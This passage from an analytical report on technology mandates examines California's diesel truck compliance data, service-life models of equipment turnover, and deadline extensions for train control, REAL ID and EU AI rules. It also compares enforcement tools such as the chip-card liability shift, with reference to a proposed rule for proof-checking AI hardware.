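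Refusing registration can also raise the compliance rate without making any truck cleaner. CARB calculates the rate from registered vehicles, so a truck that loses its registration may drop out of the count. When CARB wrote that it had brought 35,000 trucks into compliance over two years, it included more than 24,000 blocked registrations. Early in 2020, FreightWaves' *New California environmental law puts thousands of truck registrations on hold* reported that about 80,000 of the state's 420,000 registered heavy-duty trucks did not comply. At the end of the year, CARB counted about 12,000 noncompliant trucks. The totals don't show how many owners had upgraded and how many had scrapped their trucks, sold them out of state or kept driving them illegally.

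Scrapping a truck helps California's air as much as cleaning it up does. Noncompliant trucks driven illegally would be a problem, but they don't seem to have been common. Field inspectors found 78 percent of trucks compliant in 2017 and 96 percent in 2021, close to the rates from registration data.

CARB's rule for off-road diesel machines, such as those on construction sites, dates from the same year as the truck rule. CARB has had trouble closing citations for these machines, and it says it does better in programmes where a vehicle's registration can be blocked. Off-road compliance stayed roughly level for the seven years up to 2021. The 2021 report gives figures of both 83 and 89 percent for that year, and the higher one matches CARB's count of 98 citations from 911 inspections. Many violations involved missing paperwork, especially in small fleets, but some owners deliberately left machines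 unregistered because the machines would not have complied. Trucks were subject to more letters and audits as well as the registration rule, so the gap between the two programmes isn't due to that rule alone.

### What came out of the exhaust

Researchers have checked the effect on emissions by sampling the plumes of passing trucks. They measure soot or NOx alongside carbon dioxide, which shows how much fuel the engine burned, and calculate grams of pollutant per kilogram of fuel. The driver doesn't have to stop, and one study can cover thousands of trucks.

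Much of this work took place at the Port of Oakland, where trucks had to meet a separate, faster rule. The share of trucks with filters rose from 2 percent in 2009 to 99 percent in 2013. Ports and rail terminals checked trucks at the gate because they had to report any non-compliant ones that entered, but two railway companies failed to report properly for years and paid $1.2 million in penalties.

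*Effects of Particle Filters and Selective Catalytic Reduction* (2015) measured emissions from about 1,400 of Oakland's port trucks. Engines from 2010–2013 with both a particle filter and selective catalytic reduction emitted 69 percent less NOx than 2004–2006 engines with neither. They also emitted 92 percent less black carbon, the main component of diesel soot, though with a margin of error of 32 points. Because the comparison is between different trucks, these reductions include the effect of every other improvement in engine design between 2006 and 2010.

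Replacing trucks reduced some pollutants more than retrofitting them did. *Driving Down* (Access Magazine, 2015) reports a large fall in NOx at Oakland, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the filters to reduce only soot. The main cause was that owners had replaced many of their older trucks with newer ones. Retrofitted filters contributed to the fall in soot, but trucks with filters also emitted more nitrogen dioxide, a harmful gas, until SCR partly reversed the increase.

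CARB says that filters remove at least 90 percent of diesel soot, but they also seem to have worked less well than that on the road. *In-Use Performance and Durability of Particle Filters on Heavy-Duty Diesel Trucks* measured emissions from several thousand trucks at the port and at the Caldecott Tunnel over several years. Compared with 2004–2006 engines without filters, black carbon was more than 90 percent lower for engines from 2010 onwards, but only 65 to 70 percent lower for 2007–2009 engines. These filters were factory-fitted, and there is little reason to expect retrofits to do better, since they have to work with engines that weren't designed for them.

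Broken filters could account for some of the shortfall. If a sound filter removes 90 percent of the soot and a broken one removes none, an average reduction of 67 percent would mean that about a quarter of the filters are broken. The true share is probably lower, because only 6.5 percent of trucks in a large random sample failed a smoke test, and the earliest filters may have been less effective even when new. *Comparing the Use of High- to Low-Cost Black Carbon and Carbon Dioxide* notes that a small percentage of trucks with filters emit far more than average, and suggests that ageing filters may be the reason. CARB also planned for faulty products in its 2014 amendments, which let owners keep operating if a manufacturer recalled their retrofit.

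### Trucks and faults that the records miss

About half of the trucks operating in California each year come from other states, and CARB's *California's Clean Truck Check* (2023) attributes 36 percent of fine-particle emissions from heavy vehicles to them. Their compliance rate is the least certain. Interstate registration records show which fleets travel to California but not which of their trucks do, so CARB's compliance calculation includes trucks that may never enter the state, and CARB treats the result as a worst case. Inspections in 2017 gave mixed support for that view: 85 percent of trucks were compliant at weigh stations near the northern border and 71 percent near the southern one.

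Since California can't block these trucks' registrations, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have also pursued the companies that hire them. Two PepsiCo subsidiaries had together hired 104 fleets with non-compliant trucks. Each subsidiary paid a penalty of $24,375 and agreed to spend three times as much on air filters for schools.

Roadside cameras can show roughly how many vehicles a register misses. Clean Truck Check, a newer CARB programme of regular emissions tests, required all owners, including those from outside the state, to register their vehicles from 2024. CARB's roadside equipment screened 110,090 vehicles that year, and only 68,075 of them (62 percent) were in the register, according to the programme's page in CARB's *Enforcement Data*. That was the first year of compulsory registration, so the share may have improved since. The EPA has said that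 California can't enforce the programme on vehicles from other states, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that California intends to continue.

A truck can also have the right engine year and still pollute. In 2021, about 7 percent of inspections for tampering found a violation. Even a careful inspector can miss a fault that shows up only in an emissions test. CARB's inspections that year found 99 percent compliance among small off-road engines, the kind in lawnmowers, but about 40 percent of such engines failed CARB's in-use tests.

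Sometimes the manufacturer is responsible. CARB's *Enforcement Data Portal* describes a 2025 settlement with Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, over undisclosed devices that caused excess emissions from its 2010–2019 engines. About 16,000 of these engines were in California. An owner who had scrapped an old truck and bought one with such an engine to meet the 2023 deadline would have appeared in CARB's records as fully compliant.

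## Service-life models of equipment replacement

California regulated diesel trucks already on the road, but the mandate that Tegmark and Omohundro propose for proof-checking hardware would mostly affect new machines. When a rule applies only to new machines, a service-life model can estimate how long the old ones will remain in use. The model has few inputs, mainly how long the machines last and how fast their number is growing.

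### Two formulas

Suppose a country has 100,000 machines that each last exactly 20 years, and owners replace each one when it fails. If their ages are evenly spread, 5,000 fail every year. Once a rule requires all new machines to comply, 5 percent of the stock complies after one year, 10 percent after two, and so on. If every unit lasts *L* years, the share of old units after *t* years is

1 − t/L,

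which reaches zero when t = L. Getting to 90 percent compliance takes 0.9L, or 18 years for a 20-year machine.

Real machines don't all fail at the same age. The opposite assumption is that age makes no difference, so a constant fraction *d* of the old units retires each year and their number shrinks as e^(−dt). If the total stock meanwhile grows at rate *g*, it multiplies by e^(gt). Dividing the first by the second gives the old share:

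e^(−dt) / e^(gt) = e^(−(g + d)t).

The noncompliant share falls to 10 percent after 2.3/(g + d) years. If machines last 20 years on average, d is 0.05, and with no growth it takes 46 years to reach 90 percent compliance. The average life is the same as before, but in this model some machines last 40 or 60 years, and they delay the end of the transition.

The table compares the two assumptions for a constant stock.

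| Average service life | Years to 90%, all lives equal | Years to 90%, constant retirement rate | Years to 99%, all lives equal | Years to 99%, constant retirement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.5 | 12 | 5 | 23 |
| 10 years | 9 | 23 | 10 | 46 |
| 20 years | 18 | 46 | 20 | 92 |
| 30 years | 27 | 69 | 30 | 138 |

The Australian surveyors who lost 3G service normally replaced their field controllers after about ten years, and American cars last about twenty years. The other two rows are only illustrations.

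For a constant stock with steady sales, the equal-lives formula gives the fastest possible result. Owners buy a fraction 1/L of the stock each year. If S(a) is the share of units that survive to age *a*, the compliant share after *t* years is

(1/L) ∫₀ᵗ S(a) da.

S(a) is at most 1, so the compliant share is at most t/L. A regulator who knows only that a machine lasts 20 years on average can therefore be sure that a rule for new machines will take at least 18 years to reach 90 percent compliance, unless the stock grows or something makes owners retire machines early.

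### What growth hides

Growth lowers the share of old machines but doesn't remove any of them. If the same 100,000 machines retire at 5 percent a year but the total grows at 30 percent a year, doubling about every 2.3 years, the stock reaches 90 percent compliance in 6.6 years instead of 46. By then there are about 720,000 machines, including 72,000 of the original 100,000. It still takes 46 years from the start for the number of old machines to fall to 10,000, however many new ones people buy.

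An attacker looking for an old machine cares about the number of old machines, 72,000, rather than the percentage. This distinction will matter a great deal for AI chips because their number is growing fast.

Growth also lowers the average age of a stock of equipment. The average car is under 7 years old in China and nearly 13 in America (Carscoops, *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old*, 2026). Chinese cars may also have shorter lives, but a fleet that has grown quickly contains many recent purchases. A rule for new cars would therefore cover a high percentage of such a fleet sooner than it would in America, even if owners in both countries scrapped their old cars at the same rate.

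When a stock shrinks, *g* is negative and the compliant share rises more slowly. The American passenger-car fleet is shrinking because buyers have moved to sport utility vehicles and pickups, which count as light trucks. *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (Littlechild, 2026) uses government data to report that the average age of passenger cars rose from 8.9 years in 2000 to 14.5 in 2025, while that of light trucks rose from 8.4 to 11.9. The average age of passenger cars rose more partly because fewer new cars have been joining the fleet.

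### A test on American cars

A fleet's average age differs from its vehicles' service life. If people buy the same number of cars every year and every car lasts 20 years, the average car on the road is 10 years old. To estimate how long American vehicles last, we need to know how many are bought and scrapped.

S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million cars and light trucks in the United States. Owners registered just over 16 million new ones in 2024 and scrapped 4.5 percent of the fleet, or about 13 million. The difference is 3 million, or 1 percent of the fleet, which matches the growth S&P Global reports. If every vehicle lasted 20 years and sales grew by 1 percent a year, the fleet would have almost exactly these rates of buying and scrapping.

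But the average vehicle in that fleet would be slightly under 10 years old. If vehicles retired at a constant rate regardless of age, the average would be about 18. The actual average is 12.8, somewhat closer to the first figure. This makes sense because people seldom scrap a nearly new car. In the data behind one of the forecasts below, only about 1.5 percent of vehicles left the register in the year they turned three.

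Electronic stability control allows a more direct test. It brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, phased in a requirement for it over model years 2009 to 2011, with every new light vehicle covered from 2012. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that analyses insurance data, the share of registered vehicles without it, either as standard or as an option, fell from 53 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. If every vehicle lasted 20 years, that share would have fallen by 5 points a year, to 8 percent. With a constant retirement rate and 1 percent growth, it would still have been 32 percent, so the actual figure is halfway between the two models' results.

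Catalytic converters took 10 years to reach 80 percent of American cars and 20 years to reach 98 percent, which also falls between the two formulas' predictions. If all cars lasted equally long, the 80 percent figure would imply a life of 12.5 years, and no old cars would have remained after that. A constant retirement rate would have brought the share to 96 percent after 20 years, so it predicted the tail better, though its estimate was slightly low.

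### From the first car to nearly all of them

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) forecast when each of several features would reach 95 percent of the fleet. The Institute has updated the forecasts several times, including in 2015 and 2024. To make them, it starts with the number of surviving vehicles of each age, projects historical sales and retirement rates forward, and fits an S-shaped curve to each feature's spread so far. The airbag and antilock brake figures below are from 2012 and the others are from 2024.

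| Feature | Regularly sold from | Required on new vehicles | 95% of fleet (forecast) | Years from first sale | Years from requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | Never | 2015 | 30 | – |
| Driver's front airbag | 1984 | From 1996, in stages | 2016 | 32 | 20 |
| Stability control | 1995 | 2011 | 2034 | 39 | 23 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2018 | 2040 | 38 | 22 |
| Automatic emergency braking (front) | 2006 | Voluntary pledge for 2022 | 2045 | 39 | 23 |

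Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012) reported the Institute's early rule of thumb that a feature takes about 30 years to go from its introduction in luxury cars to 95 percent of vehicles. That fits the first two rows, but the newer features are taking nearly 40 years. The time from requirement to 95 percent varies much less, from 20 to 23 years, and is close to the 19 years that the equal-lives formula gives for a 20-year car. The agreement is partly luck, because manufacturers had already fitted each feature to many vehicles before the requirement, which shortened the wait, and the spread in cars' lifetimes lengthened it.

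The requirements seem to have made less difference than one might expect, because manufacturers were already fitting the equipment to most new cars by the time regulators acted. In 2010, antilock brakes and driver's airbags were each available on 88 percent of registered vehicles, although the regulator had required only the airbags. Stability control was standard on 91 percent of new models that year, shortly before it became compulsory on all of them.

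The Institute also estimated how much time a mandate would save for systems that warn of or prevent a frontal crash. In 2012 it expected them to reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2049, or 15 years sooner, in 2034, if every new vehicle had one from 2013. In the 2015 update, the date without a mandate was 2045, and a mandate from 2016 would have brought it forward by only 6 years. The main reason was probably that manufacturers had begun offering the systems much more widely, on 42 percent of new models in 2014 compared with 12 percent in 2010. A mandate saves the most time when manufacturers would otherwise adopt a technology slowly, as they presumably would with proof-checking hardware, which does little for the person who buys it. But even with immediate and full compliance, the transition in the 2012 forecast would have taken 21 years, because the old cars still had to wear out.

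Slow replacement is tolerable for cars because each equipped car is safer even if the cars around it lack the equipment. The National Safety Council cites a projection that driver-assistance features could prevent about 249,400 deaths between 2021 and 2050, although older cars without them will remain on the road for nearly all of that period.

### Why the forecasts slipped

The Institute's date for stability control has moved later across these three editions, from 2029 to 2032 and then to 2034. The feature was already compulsory before the first forecast, so manufacturers can't have caused the delay. The likely cause is that people are keeping cars longer. According to aftermarket MATTERS's *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026), scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 averaged about a fifth below those of the previous 15 years, which kept about 22 million vehicles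 from being scrapped. In a constant stock, a retirement rate one fifth lower makes every stage take a quarter longer, so 18 years becomes 22.5.

The 2012 edition assumed that vehicles would retire at past rates and that sales would stay at 10 million a year, the average over a period that included the recession. The later editions allowed for slower retirement and rising sales. The 2024 edition reports that small changes in the retirement trend hardly affected its results, but a drop of one fifth is not a small change. It also assumed that sales would grow by 0.7 percent a year, down from 2 percent in the 2015 edition, and this change alone would push the date back.

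The Institute's forecast for rear cameras slipped from 2036 to 2040, but it had changed what it counted. In 2015 it included every car sold with a camera as an option, even if the buyer didn't choose one. By 2024 it was estimating how many cars actually had a camera. In 2023, cameras were available on 66 percent of registered vehicles and fitted to about 57 percent.

A mandate can slow retirement if it makes new machines more expensive. Littlechild lists the price of new cars among the reasons drivers keep old ones, and any owner facing a costly new safety component would make a similar calculation. Buyers can also rush to order old models just before a rule takes effect. If they bring forward two years of purchases, the last old machines sold before the deadline are no younger than they would otherwise have been, but there are more of them, so new sales take longer to reduce their share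 of the machines in use.

The models are least reliable for the last few percent of equipment. The Institute's curve approaches 100 percent without reaching it, and in 2024 no feature had reached 100 percent. Collectors keep some cars almost indefinitely. The Institute says it was only trying to predict when the vast majority of vehicles would have a feature. That is reasonable for insurance, but a similar forecast for proof-checking hardware would leave out the machines that matter most to an attacker.

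### Getting ahead of wear

Service life limits the speed of a transition only if owners are allowed to keep using their existing equipment. Several kinds of policy remove that limit.

When old equipment can be retrofitted, a transition doesn't have to wait for it to wear out. The United States was able to end analogue television just over two years after all new sets had to include digital tuners, because converter boxes kept old sets useful. That was far too soon for the old sets to have worn out. The supply of parts and installers then limits the speed of the transition, as alarm companies found before both of their network shut-offs.

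In the formulas, a ban on use or a hard cutoff is a sudden jump in the retirement rate *d*. For owners of newer machines, it is also the most expensive way to complete a transition. If the cutoff comes ten years after the last sale of a machine built to last twenty, the owner of the newest unit loses half its working life. Announcing the cutoff long in advance reduces this loss only if manufacturers promptly stop selling the old version, but makers of alarms and cars kept selling it.

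Scrappage payments are meant to remove old machines that owners would otherwise keep. But an owner whose machine is about to fail will take almost any offer, while one who uses a good machine every day will want close to its full value. A modest payment therefore removes many machines that would soon have been scrapped anyway, so the number scrapped overstates its effect. Someone who wanted an old machine because it lacked a safety component would not sell it at all.

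### Machines that leave the register

A machine's service life includes its use after resale. If a laboratory sells a machine after seven years to another laboratory that uses it for eight, the formula should use 15 years. Estimates based on how often well-funded buyers upgrade, or on how long they take to write equipment off, will be too short wherever there is a good second-hand market.

Export makes the national figures look better while the machines keep running abroad. The Highway Loss Data Institute calculates retirement from falling registrations, so a car shipped overseas disappears from its data just as a crushed one does. That works for American road safety, but not for a danger that can cross borders, because the exported machines still matter. Suppose old machines leave a country's register at a rate of 5 percent a year, and owners scrap three of every five and export the other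 two. After 20 years the register shows 37 percent of the original machines. If foreign owners also scrap theirs at 3 percent a year, 55 percent are still running somewhere.

Equipment turnover can also finish well before the transition does. A service-life model would have predicted roughly when US federal networks could carry IPv6, but not that agencies would still be running IPv4 alongside it years later.

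## Comparisons of deadline extensions across mandates

A service-life model counts from the day a rule takes effect, so its forecast moves later if the authorities postpone that day. Nobody seems to have counted how often governments postpone deadlines for replacing technology. The nearest counts are of missed deadlines that Congress had set for federal agencies to write regulations. *Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*, from the libertarian think tank R Street (2015), reports that agencies missed 1,400 of the 2,684 deadlines with specific dates set between 1996 and 2014, or 52 percent. R Street's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* also cites Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group, which looked at 159 regulations in 2011 and found that agencies had not completed 78 percent of the required actions on time.

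These figures cover officials' delays in issuing rules, not owners' delays in installing equipment. They are still relevant because owners often can't comply until somebody has written the detailed requirements. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* also notes that even basic statistics on deadlines are missing.

The remaining evidence is individual cases, which are biased towards notorious delays. The American television shut-off, the chip deadline for fuel pumps and Britain's smart meter targets all slipped. But some first deadlines hold. The FCC refused two requests to postpone the end of analogue mobile service in 2008, and Britain closed its last analogue television transmitters in 2012, as it had planned in 2005.

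### Automatic brakes for American trains

On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, the United States enacted a law requiring positive train control by 31 December 2015. This system automatically stops a train if its driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a section of track where people are working. The law originally covered about 70,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

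Some of the parts existed in 2008, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together on this scale. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) lists more than 20 major components, including locomotive computers, trackside units and office servers. Trains also run on other companies' tracks, so every railway's system had to work with its neighbours'. One large freight company had to work out with 260 other operators whether their trains needed the equipment. Only two suppliers made the office servers, and one small railway couldn't get suppliers to return its calls until a larger railway intervened.

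The government caused some of the delay itself. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015), the FCC halted construction of the radio poles for over a year from May 2013 while it worked out how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, took about seven months to review the first safety plan it received. Such plans can exceed 5,000 pages.

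In 2012, Congress considered extending the deadline but did not. By September 2015, 20 of the 29 railways that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three more could not give a date. Only five expected to have their own tracks ready on time.

The railways then threatened to cut services. Union Pacific told customers in its *Positive Train Control Update* (2015) that without an extension it would refuse chemicals that are toxic to inhale and end all passenger services on its lines by the end of the year. It asked them to contact Congress. BNSF, another large freight railway, said it would probably have to halt freight and passenger traffic, according to Transport Topics' *BNSF Pressures Congress to Extend 2015 Rail Safety Deadline*. Water utilities warned that they could run short of disinfectant, and farm groups predicted a shortage of fertiliser.

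The threat was a lobbying tactic, but it may also have been serious. The FRA's planned fine of $25,000 for wilfully failing to finish a section of track was small for a company that had already spent $1.8 billion on the system. But the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that a railway running trains in breach of the law could also lose its insurance cover and face lawsuits after any accident. Congress did not test the threat, and on 29 October 2015 it moved the deadline to 31 December 2018.

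The new law also offered up to two more years, but only to railways that had installed all their hardware and acquired their radio frequencies by the end of 2018. The extra time was for finishing operational work such as testing, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background*. Four railways had finished everything by the end of 2018, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required miles. This was twelve years after the original law and five years after the first deadline.

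The 2020 date probably held because of the conditions attached to it. A railway that had put off buying hardware, hoping for another extension, would not have qualified for the extra two years. The FRA also had only 41 railways to supervise, so it could check each one, and the government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

### Twenty years of REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 set minimum security standards for driving licences and state identity cards. Federal agencies would stop accepting cards that fell short, including at airport checkpoints. But the states issue the cards, and by 2009 at least 25 had passed laws opposing the Act, according to Fox News. Their objections included the cost and the loss of privacy.

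The dates in the table come from Fox News, the Center for Immigration Studies (an advocacy group), and StateScoop's *Real ID enforcement delayed again after pandemic-era backlogs*.

| Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2008 | Moved to May 2011 after opposition from the states |
| May 2011 | Not met; only 13 states met the standards in December 2012, and the others got a deferral |
| October 2020 | Moved to October 2021 because of the pandemic |
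| October 2021 | Moved to May 2023 |
| May 2023 | Moved to May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Kept, but travellers without a valid card could still fly |

Every state was issuing REAL ID-compliant cards by 2020, so the remaining holdouts were mostly cardholders. WHYY's *REAL ID enforcement is delayed again to 2025* reports that 43 percent of cards complied in 2021. The share had reached 56 percent by January 2024, according to the Transportation Security Administration's 2025 rule, *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies*. It was growing by only about 0.56 percent a month, and at that pace it would not have reached 90 percent until 2031.

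TSA blamed this partly on the earlier extensions, which had led people to expect another. The government had also tended to announce each extension several months before the deadline, around the time people might have started to worry about it. Another explanation for some of the delay is that many people replace a licence only when it expires.

TSA considered a further extension but kept the date of 7 May 2025 and let agencies phase in enforcement until May 2027, for example by giving warnings first. It feared that turning away large numbers of passengers would create long queues, which might distract security staff and attract terrorists. Some commenters on the plan objected that the public would see phased enforcement as another extension.

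The day before the REAL ID deadline, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told Congress that 81 percent of travellers had compliant cards and that the rest "will be allowed to fly", according to the Associated Press' *Homeland Security chief says travelers with no REAL ID can fly* (2025). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US agency says nearly 7% of air travelers* (2025) reported that more than 93 percent of travellers at checkpoints had acceptable documents. The later figure also counted passports and other accepted documents, so the 12-point difference doesn't mean that compliance rose by that much.

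For the rest of 2025, travellers without an acceptable document got extra screening and a warning. A $45 fee followed in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Still don’t have a REAL ID?* (2025). TripInfo's *TSA Successfully Rolls Out TSA ConfirmID* (2026) reports TSA's early estimate that 95 to 99 percent of travellers then had acceptable documents, up from Homeland Security's figure of 94 percent in December. These figures cover only people who turned up at an airport, who had the most reason to get a new card, so the share of all licences that comply could be much lower.

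TSA kept its deadline by reducing the penalty to a $45 charge, since it was never likely to turn away one passenger in fourteen.

### The European Union's high-risk AI rules

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. These were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the final regulation to 29 June 2026, five weeks before the deadline. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

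The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards and guidelines were not ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that these are meant to turn the law's general requirements into procedures companies can follow. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses had been worried about the original date because the standards and guidelines were missing. The postponement was also part of a wider campaign to simplify European regulation, so a political wish to lighten the burden on companies probably contributed.

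A company that had spent nothing on compliance by November 2025 had made the cheaper choice, at least for the moment. But the requirements were still unfinished, so it's hard to blame companies for not meeting them.

### Threats that are not worth carrying out

Missing standards can't explain the REAL ID extensions, since any driver could have applied for a compliant card by 2020. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a more general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement. Kydland and Prescott called such a policy time inconsistent because it is the best plan when the government announces it but not when the time comes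 to carry it out, even if nobody has learned anything new.

A deadline can fail if most people haven't upgraded by the day, because enforcing it might stop trains or leave passengers stranded, which makes an extension look better. If nearly everyone has upgraded, enforcement causes little disruption.

This gives owners a reason to wait. Let *q* be the chance of an extension, *s* the amount an owner saves by waiting if it comes, and *p* the penalty if it doesn't. Waiting pays on average if

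q × s > (1 − q) × p, or equivalently q > p/(p + s).

If waiting saves an owner $1,000 when the deadline is extended and brings a $4,000 penalty when it isn't, the owner should wait only if the chance of an extension is above 80 percent. If so many owners are late that the regulator can penalize only one in four, the average penalty falls to $1,000, and waiting is worthwhile when the chance is above 50 percent. Each owner who waits also makes an extension more likely. The same rule could therefore end with nearly everyone on time or nearly everyone late, depending on what owners expect. Each extension makes them expect another. Owners who comply early may then regret it, as the Californian trucking firms did when the state relaxed its diesel rule.

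Lobbying can make enforcement look more harmful. Union Pacific's letter gave its customers as much reason to fear the deadline as the company had, and they passed the message on to Congress. Holdouts have more leverage when the public depends on them. The alarm companies that asked the FCC for more time in 2007 had less because they could not threaten the supply of drinking water.

A bigger penalty can't fix a shortage of suppliers, because owners can't install something that nobody sells. Outsiders may struggle to tell a shortage from delay by owners, since an owner who simply waited can also blame the suppliers. The best check is probably whether the owners who could get the equipment finished on time. Of the five railways that expected to meet the 2015 deadline, GAO found that four were not using the system that the biggest freight companies had chosen, whose office server was still in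 final testing. The fifth was using it, but had changed suppliers after problems getting a server. This suggests that supply problems did hold the railways back, and that they were not just waiting for Congress to extend the deadline.

### The case for moving the date

Congress set the 2015 deadline a few weeks after a disaster, before anyone had finished designing the system, and had little idea how long the work would take. By 2015 it knew much more, and a government doesn't necessarily gain anything by refusing to use new information. Time inconsistency is a good argument against granting extensions to people who could have complied, but a weak one against correcting a bad estimate.

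Rushing also has dangers. Some railways installed hardware before the software was final, and one small railway told GAO that it had found thousands of defects in testing. In the year before the deadline, laboratory tests found two faults in the onboard software serious enough to suspend trial running. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2011 collision in China that killed 40 passengers, and says it later emerged that the operators had not tested the train control system enough. Britain made a milder version of the same mistake with its first smart meters.

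The delay also led to deaths. Fatal crashes in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018 happened where railways were still installing positive train control. The FRA estimated in 1999 that the system could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year over the previous decade. At that rate, five years of delay would lead to up to 35 deaths, though probably fewer, because parts of the network were already protected. The FRA valued the safety benefits at $90 million a year. Halting passenger trains and deliveries of water treatment chemicals across the country could have done more damage than that within weeks, so the first extension was probably the right decision by the time Congress made it.

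The same calculation could give a very different result for a machine that might help someone cause a pandemic. Even so, a regulator of proof-checking hardware might find it hard to refuse an extension. If hospitals and banks still relied on GPUs without the component at the deadline, switching them off would do obvious and immediate harm, while the danger of leaving them on would be uncertain.

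## Comparisons of enforcement tools

A liability shift is easier to enforce than a rule that would stop trains or turn passengers away, so the card networks could let theirs take effect in October 2015 even though most shops weren't ready. The table compares the liability shift with four other enforcement tools.

| Tool | Who pays for the upgrade | What a holdout loses | What the authority must be able to observe |
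|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shift | The owner | Money, if a preventable loss occurs | Each loss, and who had not upgraded |
| Subsidy | Mostly whoever funds it | The payment | That a claimant has upgraded |
| Hard cutoff | The owner | All use of the device | Only the network or service it switches off |
| Procurement rule | The supplier at first, then usually the buyer | Sales to that buyer | Its own purchases |
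| Ban on use | The owner | Legal use, and a fine if caught | Every machine in use, and whether it complies |

The tools an authority can use often depend on the last column. California could refuse to register old trucks because owners already had to register them. A procurement rule is easy to check, but federal agencies bought equipment that could carry IPv6 and then kept using IPv4.

A liability shift also requires a way to collect the money. The card networks already had one, so nobody had to inspect millions of shops for old card readers. When a cardholder reports a payment they didn't make, the bank checks whether the network's rules put the loss on the shop. If so, the shop's payment processor takes the money from the shop's account, and the shop can dispute this. In the first year after the shift, shops won back about a sixth of the money that banks reclaimed for in-person fraud on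 signature payments, according to figures in the 2018 chargeback study by Hayashi and colleagues.

### Two sides that wait for each other

*The Economics of Retail Payments Security* (Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan, 2015) uses game theory to explain why payment companies put off security upgrades. In one example, two firms choose between a strong technology that works only if both adopt it and a weaker one that works alone. Each firm gets 10 if both choose the strong one, but a firm that chooses it alone gets nothing. A firm that chooses the weaker one gets 7 whatever the other does. Choosing the strong technology is worth the risk only if a firm thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to choose it too, so two cautious firms could each wait for the other indefinitely.

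American chip cards were a harder case, because shops had nothing to gain even if the banks went first. Hayashi and colleagues model this as a game with hypothetical numbers, in which chips prevent fraud worth 4 if both sides adopt them, and adopting them costs each side 2. Each cell gives the shop's payoff and then the bank's.

| Shop's reader | Bank's card | Before the liability shift | After it |
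|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Chip | Stripe only | −2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| Stripe only | Chip | 0, −2 | −4, 2 |
| Chip | Chip | −2, 2 | −2, 2 |

Before the shift, a shop that bought a chip reader paid 2 and the bank got all the savings, so the shop did better without one whatever the bank did. The bank could foresee this, so it had no reason to issue chip cards. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side would change alone, was for neither to upgrade.

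The shift changes only the third row. A bank that issues chip cards now spends 2 and passes losses of 4 to any shop without a chip reader, so it gains 2 even if no shop upgrades. Once the bank issues chip cards, the shop can either lose 4 or spend 2 on a reader, so it buys the reader. In the new equilibrium, both upgrade.

The rule therefore works by giving the bank a reason to upgrade first. In the version that Hayashi and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, the bank's payoff in that row is −2 instead of 2. This must be a misprint, since it contradicts their text, but it shows how much the outcome depends on that number. If the bank lost 2 by upgrading first, both sides could keep waiting. If it could pass on only part of the fraud losses, and that part was less than 2, neither side would upgrade. Visa's temporary limits on what banks could reclaim, introduced in 2016, weakened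 the incentive in this way.

The two payoffs add up to zero whether neither side upgrades or both do, because upgrading costs the two sides 4 in total and saves them 4. In this example, the shift makes banks better off by 2 and shops worse off by 2. If each upgrade cost 3, both sides would still upgrade, and they would spend 6 to prevent losses of 4. The bank would buy chip cards to pass the loss on, and the shop would then buy a reader to avoid it. Hayashi and colleagues warn against judging fairness from their numbers, which leave out possible benefits such as lower card fees for shops and easier mobile payments.

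A subsidy could produce the same equilibrium. If somebody paid each shop slightly more than 2 to install a reader, shops would upgrade under the old rule and banks would follow.

### Early adopters and stranded owners

The need for compatibility can delay a transition even when nobody can pass losses to anyone else. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, note that many products are more useful when other people have compatible ones. If an installed base can switch only gradually, the early adopters suffer most from the temporary incompatibility. This can block a worthwhile change, an effect Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". Organisations that adopted IPv6 early, for example, paid to run two systems for up to two decades.

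A switch can also happen even when it does more harm than good, because new buyers have little reason to consider the people it strands with the old technology. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess momentum".

A hard cutoff is a strong remedy for inertia because it makes everyone switch at about the same time, so nobody is an early adopter for long. It also strands the most devices, as happened with alarms and cars that relied on 3G. A subsidy can compensate early adopters for their extra costs. A procurement rule can create enough early users to make compatible products worth selling.

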